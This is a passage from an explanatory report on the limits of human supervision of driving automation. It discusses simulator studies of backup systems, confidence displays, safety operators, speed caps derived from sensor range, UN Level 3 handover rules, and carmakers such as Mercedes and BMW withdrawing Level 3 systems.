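In 19 of the 45 collisions with backup, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the car. Another 18 came from faults in how the simulator switched control. In one especially damaging fault, the software mistakenly required drivers to look at the road for four seconds before regaining control, instead of the intended two. A distracted driver who looked up as the motorcycle appeared had two seconds left, so could not regain control in time. A real backup system would need to return control as soon as the driver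 steers or brakes firmly.

Cabrall and colleagues conclude from the time cars spent off the road and drivers' own ratings that the more selective version reduced needless take-overs without making driving less safe. But the selective version had far more collisions, with 33 in 50 encounters compared with 12 in 52. Speed may explain part of the difference, because the other version slowed the car whenever it took over and was in control 56% of the time, compared with 17% for the selective version. A car at a steady 70 km/h would have reached the motorcycle about 2,300 m along the route, but drivers with the other version covered only 1,937 m on average in the measured period, so some may never have reached it.

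The evidence that backup improved lane-keeping is also weaker than the abstract suggests. Drivers with backup spent 4% of the time off the road, compared with 7% for those without automation, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068).

The researchers also hid the backup from half of the drivers who had it, reasoning that people cannot rely on a feature they do not know about. Hiding it made no measurable difference, but the drives lasted under three minutes, which is too short for overreliance to develop. Hiding it in a real car could be dangerous, because a driver who does not know that the car has taken control will not understand why it has stopped responding to the wheel.

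The experiment supports the idea that people pay more attention when driving than when supervising, but it does not support the claim that this particular backup was safe. Automatic emergency braking is a simpler backup because it can act without first taking the steering away from the driver, and there is better evidence for it.

### Showing how sure the car is

A confidence display shows the driver how well the automation is working, for instance with a bar that shrinks when lane markings fade. In principle, it lets drivers relax when conditions are easy and concentrate when they are not. It could help drivers base their trust on current conditions rather than on a long record of trouble-free driving.

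But a display of the system's confidence cannot warn of an obstacle the system has not detected. In Philadelphia, the Ford's stored data showed no vehicle ahead from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact. A display based on those data could not have shown uncertainty about the stationary car, and on a road with clear lane markings it might have shown high confidence. The car can report low confidence only if it detects signs that its information is poor, such as a blurred image or a disagreement between camera and radar. Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility often failed at this simpler task in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

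A display that is usually right can also make the failures it misses more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers without a display catch 72% of the automation's failures. With one, they catch 95% of the failures it flags but only 50% of the others, because the display has reassured them. If it flags 60% of failures, drivers catch 77% overall, but if it flags only 40%, they catch 68%, which is worse than having no display. The display helps only if it flags more than about 49% of failures.

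Before fitting such a display, a manufacturer would therefore need to know what share of failures it flags. It could estimate this by replaying recorded failures from its cars and checking whether the display would have flagged a problem in the seconds before each one. A display that reliably flags glare or worn lane markings could be worth having, but the manufacturer should present it as a warning about those conditions rather than as a general confidence score, which drivers could easily take as an assurance that the road is clear.

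### Manual driving and practice with failures

The car could also hand control back at regular intervals, so that the driver maintains their driving skills and gets a break from monitoring. If it required five minutes of manual driving after every half hour of automation, the person would drive for about 14% of the journey. Each change of control carries a small risk, so the car would have to choose quiet stretches of road for the handovers.

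Regular manual driving may preserve skill, but the BlueCruise crashes suggest that it would not be enough, since neither followed a long, unbroken period of supervision. In the Delft simulator, supervisors became distracted within three minutes. Regular manual driving does little to stop a driver from looking at a phone soon after the automation comes back on.

The evidence for practice with failures is stronger, at least in the short term. In the Delft experiment, 10 of the 13 supervisors with their hands off the wheel did nothing about the tree. A minute later, only 2 of the 13 did nothing about the motorcycle, although they had less time to respond. Cabrall and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning, but do not expect the same on real roads, where failures are much rarer. The first failure may also have taught participants that they were allowed to steer. Only 2 of the 13 supervisors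 who had a hand on the wheel from the start failed to respond to the tree.

Two people who had driven into a tree a minute earlier still did not respond to the motorcycle. Practice can therefore reduce missed failures without eliminating them. It also has to be repeated to keep drivers alert, and nobody can safely make a private car fail in traffic to provide that practice.

An employer can stage failures on a closed track, which makes practice more realistic for test operators than for private drivers. Suppose a system fails once in 50,000 miles and an operator covers 100 miles a shift. The operator would meet a real failure about once in 500 shifts, or roughly every two years. One staged failure a month would add about 24 in that time. The staged failures would need to be unannounced and varied, because an operator who knows one is coming practises only the movement.

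### People paid to watch

Test operators have one advantage over private drivers, because their employer can set their hours, check their work and pay a second person to help. But they face the same problem of attention, as Cabrall points out, and the Tempe crash showed how serious the consequences can be.

The operator in Tempe looked down 34% of the time the car was moving. If a second person had looked away just as often, and at unrelated moments, both would have been looking away about 12% of the time. In practice the moments would be related, because two people in a car talk to each other and may each assume the other is watching. In laboratory studies, working in pairs also did not stop people from missing rare targets.

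The second person's duties and seat also matter. In Uber's earlier crews, that person was busy with a laptop. A person without a brake pedal has to shout, and if that adds one second, a car at 44 mph travels another 20 m. A second person therefore helps most with hazards that develop over several seconds, such as a pedestrian who has started to cross a wide road. Adding a second person nearly doubles the wages for each vehicle.

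When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its safety monitors sat in the front passenger seat, without a steering wheel or pedals. Someone in that seat can still stop the car if it gets stuck or its software can't handle a situation, but would have difficulty steering around an obstacle that appears two seconds ahead. Such a service depends on the software to avoid sudden collisions, even with an employee on board.

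Limits on shift length mainly address fatigue. Attention in monitoring tasks can decline within half an hour, so rotating operators every 30 minutes is likely to help more than shortening an eight-hour shift to six. But rest does not prevent deliberate distraction, such as an operator choosing to watch television.

Checking the video is a cheaper remedy for that. A supervisor who reviewed a few randomly chosen minutes from each shift would probably notice a habit like the Tempe operator's within days. Reviews also let a manager coach specific habits, such as where an operator puts their phone, before a crash happens. Uber already had the cameras, but reviews work only if somebody carries them out.

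### Capping the speed

The alternative is to ask less of the person. The most direct way is to keep the car slow enough to stop within the distance its sensors can reliably see. Setting the stopping distance equal to the detection range R and solving for speed gives

v = √(a²·t² + 2·a·R) − a·t

where t is the delay before braking and a the deceleration. Suppose the sensors reliably detect a stationary car at 100 m, the system takes 0.5 seconds to respond and the car brakes at 7 m/s². The highest safe speed is then about 34 m/s (76 mph). If the car relies on a driver who needs 2.5 seconds, it falls to about 24 m/s (53 mph).

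The table adds other assumed conditions, with deceleration on a wet road set at 4 m/s².

| Reliable detection | Road | Car brakes after 0.5 s | Driver brakes after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Dry | 76 mph | 53 mph |
| 100 m | Wet | 59 mph | 45 mph |
| 60 m | Dry | 57 mph | 37 mph |
| 15 m | Dry | 26 mph | 12 mph |

The detection distance must be one the car can achieve with the hardest obstacles it is likely to meet, including an unlit car at night. In Philadelphia, the stationary car first appeared in the Ford's stored data at 15 m. If the Ford could not detect such a car from farther away, the cap would be 26 mph, which is too slow for a motorway. A manufacturer would then have to improve the sensors or keep the system off dark roads.

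A cap also doesn't guarantee that the car will brake, since the software may never select the obstacle as a threat. But it makes that failure less deadly and gives the driver more time to respond.

Carmakers allow speeds far above any such cap. BlueCruise's hands-required mode works at up to 113 mph, which the NTSB calls "clearly excessive". At that speed, a car that responded in 0.5 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² would need about 207 m to stop. When a driver accelerated past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car switched to hands-required mode and kept steering.

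The NTSB wants the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that tie each system's top speed to what all its safety features can handle together. It also asked Ford to reduce how far above the speed limit drivers can set the cruise control, taking traffic and road complexity into account.

Drivers would dislike a strict speed cap, and a car doing 55 mph in 75 mph traffic is also a hazard. The manufacturer can avoid much of both problems by disabling the automation where its safe speed is too low for the traffic, instead of slowing the car. The driver then drives at the speed of traffic and knows that braking is their responsibility.

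### Keeping other protections on, and choosing the road

Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking in the Mach-E and still use BlueCruise, although the braking came back on the next time they started the car. The NTSB asked Ford to require it whenever BlueCruise is on. This would be an easy improvement, and drivers relying on automation are the most likely to need emergency braking. But it would not have changed either crash, since emergency braking was on in both and did not activate.

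Restricting where the system works can help more. Ford allows hands-free driving only on roads it calls Blue Zones, which have entry and exit ramps, detailed maps, and lanes that meet limits on width and curvature. The car enforces the restriction, so it doesn't depend on the driver's judgement. The NTSB considers this a good safeguard, but both crashes happened in Blue Zones. Although the rules exclude junctions and sharp bends, drivers can still come upon a broken-down car in the dark.

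The restrictions could be extended to work zones. BlueCruise did not switch off simply because a car entered a work zone, though closed or narrowed lanes would usually end hands-free mode. The Philadelphia lanes had not narrowed enough to end it. NTSB suggests that cars could reduce the permitted speed in work zones or alert inattentive drivers sooner. A car that recognises the orange signs could also return control before the work zone begins, while the driver still has plenty of time to take over.

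Both BlueCruise crashes happened at night, so a rule that allowed hands-free driving only in daylight would have prohibited it in both cases. The rule would also stop people from using the feature on a long drive home at night, when many want it most.

Earlier warnings are less restrictive, but they depend on early detection. A driver who responds in 2.5 seconds needs nearly five seconds of warning to stop from 74.7 mph. The Mach-E's collision warning could act on radar alone for moving objects, which allows earlier warnings about slow traffic than about a stationary car. Manufacturers could extend radar-only warnings to stationary objects, perhaps only while the driver is looking away, but this would cause more false alarms.

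### How a Level 3 car hands over

A Level 3 car has to handle sudden obstacles itself, while the driver has the slower task of taking over on request. The main international rule is UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems. According to the text on MarkLines, an automotive information service, the system must manage all situations, including failures, while it is active. It must be able to hand over safely and stop if the driver does not respond properly. When it issues a take-over request, it must suspend anything the driver is watching or doing on the car's own screens.

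The original regulation also set a minimum following distance, which a copy on Lexploria, a legal database, gives as

d_min = v·t_front

where v is the car's speed and t_front a minimum time gap that depends on it. A longer gap gives the car more time to respond in a cut-out. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h (81 mph) and added lane changes and rules on safe stops.

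A safe stop is much harder at the higher speed. The example below assumes that the car gives the driver ten seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² until it stops. Distances are rounded to the nearest 10 m.

| Speed | Travelled while waiting | Travelled while stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 170 m | 30 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 260 m | 90 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 360 m | 160 m | 520 m |

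The car can plan that far ahead for a motorway exit because its map shows where the exit is. When its sensors first detect a stationary car at 100 m, it does not have that much warning and has to brake or steer at once, without waiting for the operator.

The United Nations adopted a broader set of rules on 24 June 2026, which should take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will have to test their systems rigorously, have their safety management audited and keep monitoring vehicles in use. The rules cover both fully autonomous driving, as described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and systems that still need a person. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company in the industry, explains that a system that needs a person must check that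 the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safer state.

The rules exist in two forms, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two further rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. If the driver of a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the standard requires the vehicle to reduce the risk by itself and to be capable of changing lanes as it does so (GlobalAutoRegs). The lane-change requirement is an important addition because a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes the kind of obstacle the San Antonio driver hit.

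### The driver who is not ready

Critics of Level 3 usually object that its fallback is a driver who may be drowsy or absorbed in a film. Such a driver takes over more slowly, but with ten seconds of warning, the delay matters less than whether the driver understands the traffic.

The safe stop works much better when the driver does not respond at all than when the driver responds badly. Under Regulation 157, the driver can override the system at any time, so someone who wakes up and grabs the wheel can end the car's protection before understanding what is happening on the road. Suspending the car's screens does not stop the driver from using a phone or reading a book. Checking for readiness helps, but a camera can confirm only that the driver's eyes are open and facing forward.

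A car could reduce this danger by handing over control gradually. For several seconds after the driver takes the wheel, it could keep emergency braking and some steering support active, and resist a sharp turn into an occupied lane. This would combine shared steering with Level 3 automation and help drivers when they are most likely to make a violent correction.

Even with these limits, a Level 3 driver has an easier task than a Level 2 driver. Supervised (Level 2) systems require the driver to stay engaged, but when the driver isn't, the handover still happens, with no request and no time allowed for it. This contradicts the claim in FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* that supervised systems avoid the handover problem by keeping the driver engaged at all times.

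### What carmakers sell

Carmakers are moving away from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz was the first to meet the international requirements, in December 2021, and sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany from May 2022. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that it worked at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic, and later at up to 95 km/h. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that the American version worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. It also reports that the system cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026.

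BMW no longer offers Level 3 on the updated 7 Series. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that the company blames weak demand but is still developing the technology. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 but shelved it before customers could buy it, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

The table compares the withdrawn systems with their supervised replacements.

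| System | Who watches the road | Where or how fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot (Level 3) | The car | Up to 95 km/h in Germany, 40 mph in the US |
| Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro (Level 2) | The driver | Motorways and cities |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 (Level 3) | The car | Motorways, up to 60 km/h |
| BMW Motorway Assistant (Level 2) | The driver | Motorways, up to 130 km/h, hands off |

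BMW's change makes safety worse in one respect. The new system requires the driver to supervise at 130 km/h, where recognising a stationary car in time is hardest, while the old one relieved the driver in slow traffic, where stopping distances are short. DonanımHaber puts the price of the old package at about €6,000 and expects the new one, which does not need the expensive lidar, to cost about €1,450.

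Liability also gives carmakers a reason to choose Level 2 over Level 3. The manufacturer may be responsible for a Level 3 crash that happens while the driver is reading, but the driver remains responsible at Level 2 under the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect that September. BMW's approval under that regulation could allow it to offer its system in about 60 countries. FleetPoint puts the cost of developing a Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, about twice that of Level 2.

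This doesn't show that Level 3 was unsafe. Jörg Burzer, Mercedes' technology chief, said Drive Pilot came too early and offered customers too little, because it worked in so few situations. Its limits on speed, light and weather kept its task manageable but also made it hard to sell. Mercedes says it is working on a version for up to 130 km/h, but has given no date.

### Improving supervised automation or skipping it

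The NTSB is the clearest advocate of improving supervised automation. It cites the two BlueCruise crashes, in which many faults came from particular design choices that Ford could change. It also points out that drivers' attention varies with the system they use, which suggests that design affects attention. The four versions of the US Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles address only Levels 3 to 5, so the systems that most people can buy have no federal guidelines.

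Yet the NTSB states in its own report that decades of research have shown that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. This is a strong argument against relying on human supervision. If this is right, better alerts and speed limits will reduce the harm but won't make people good at monitoring.

Google reached that conclusion early, after its self-driving project, which became Waymo, let employees try a motorway system that they had to supervise. Cameras in the cars showed people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take over, as John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, explained in 2017. The videos do not show how often people behaved this way, and the cars lacked the driver monitoring that is common today.

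Companies that skipped supervised automation for customers still needed people to watch the unreliable software until it was good enough, so they paid test operators to do it. That is still the better arrangement, because there are far fewer operators than car owners, and an employer can train them, film them and limit their hours, which is more control than any carmaker has over its customers. Uber used too little of that control in Tempe, but it could have used more.

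Cabrall and colleagues propose another way to avoid having people supervise automation, in which people keep driving and the automation backs them up. Their simulator results show that the idea still needs a lot of work. But it does not require a car that can drive itself, which matters because Mercedes does not expect Level 4 in its private cars until after 2030.

The disagreement depends partly on whether the benefits of supervised automation justify its risks. If it prevented many crashes, drivers' lapses might be acceptable. The IIHS comparison of similar cars found no such benefit, although it could have missed a modest one. Until someone shows a larger benefit, the main arguments for supervised automation are convenience and the money it earns. 凤凰网 cites a forecast by the consultancy Capgemini that the driver assistance market will grow from $24 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in the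 early 2030s.

With that much money at stake, carmakers are unlikely to stop selling it. Regulators could still require a manufacturer to show that its car can stop for a stationary vehicle at night, without the driver's help, at every speed at which it allows hands-free driving. A company that couldn't do so would have to lower the top speed for hands-free driving or leave the driving to the driver.
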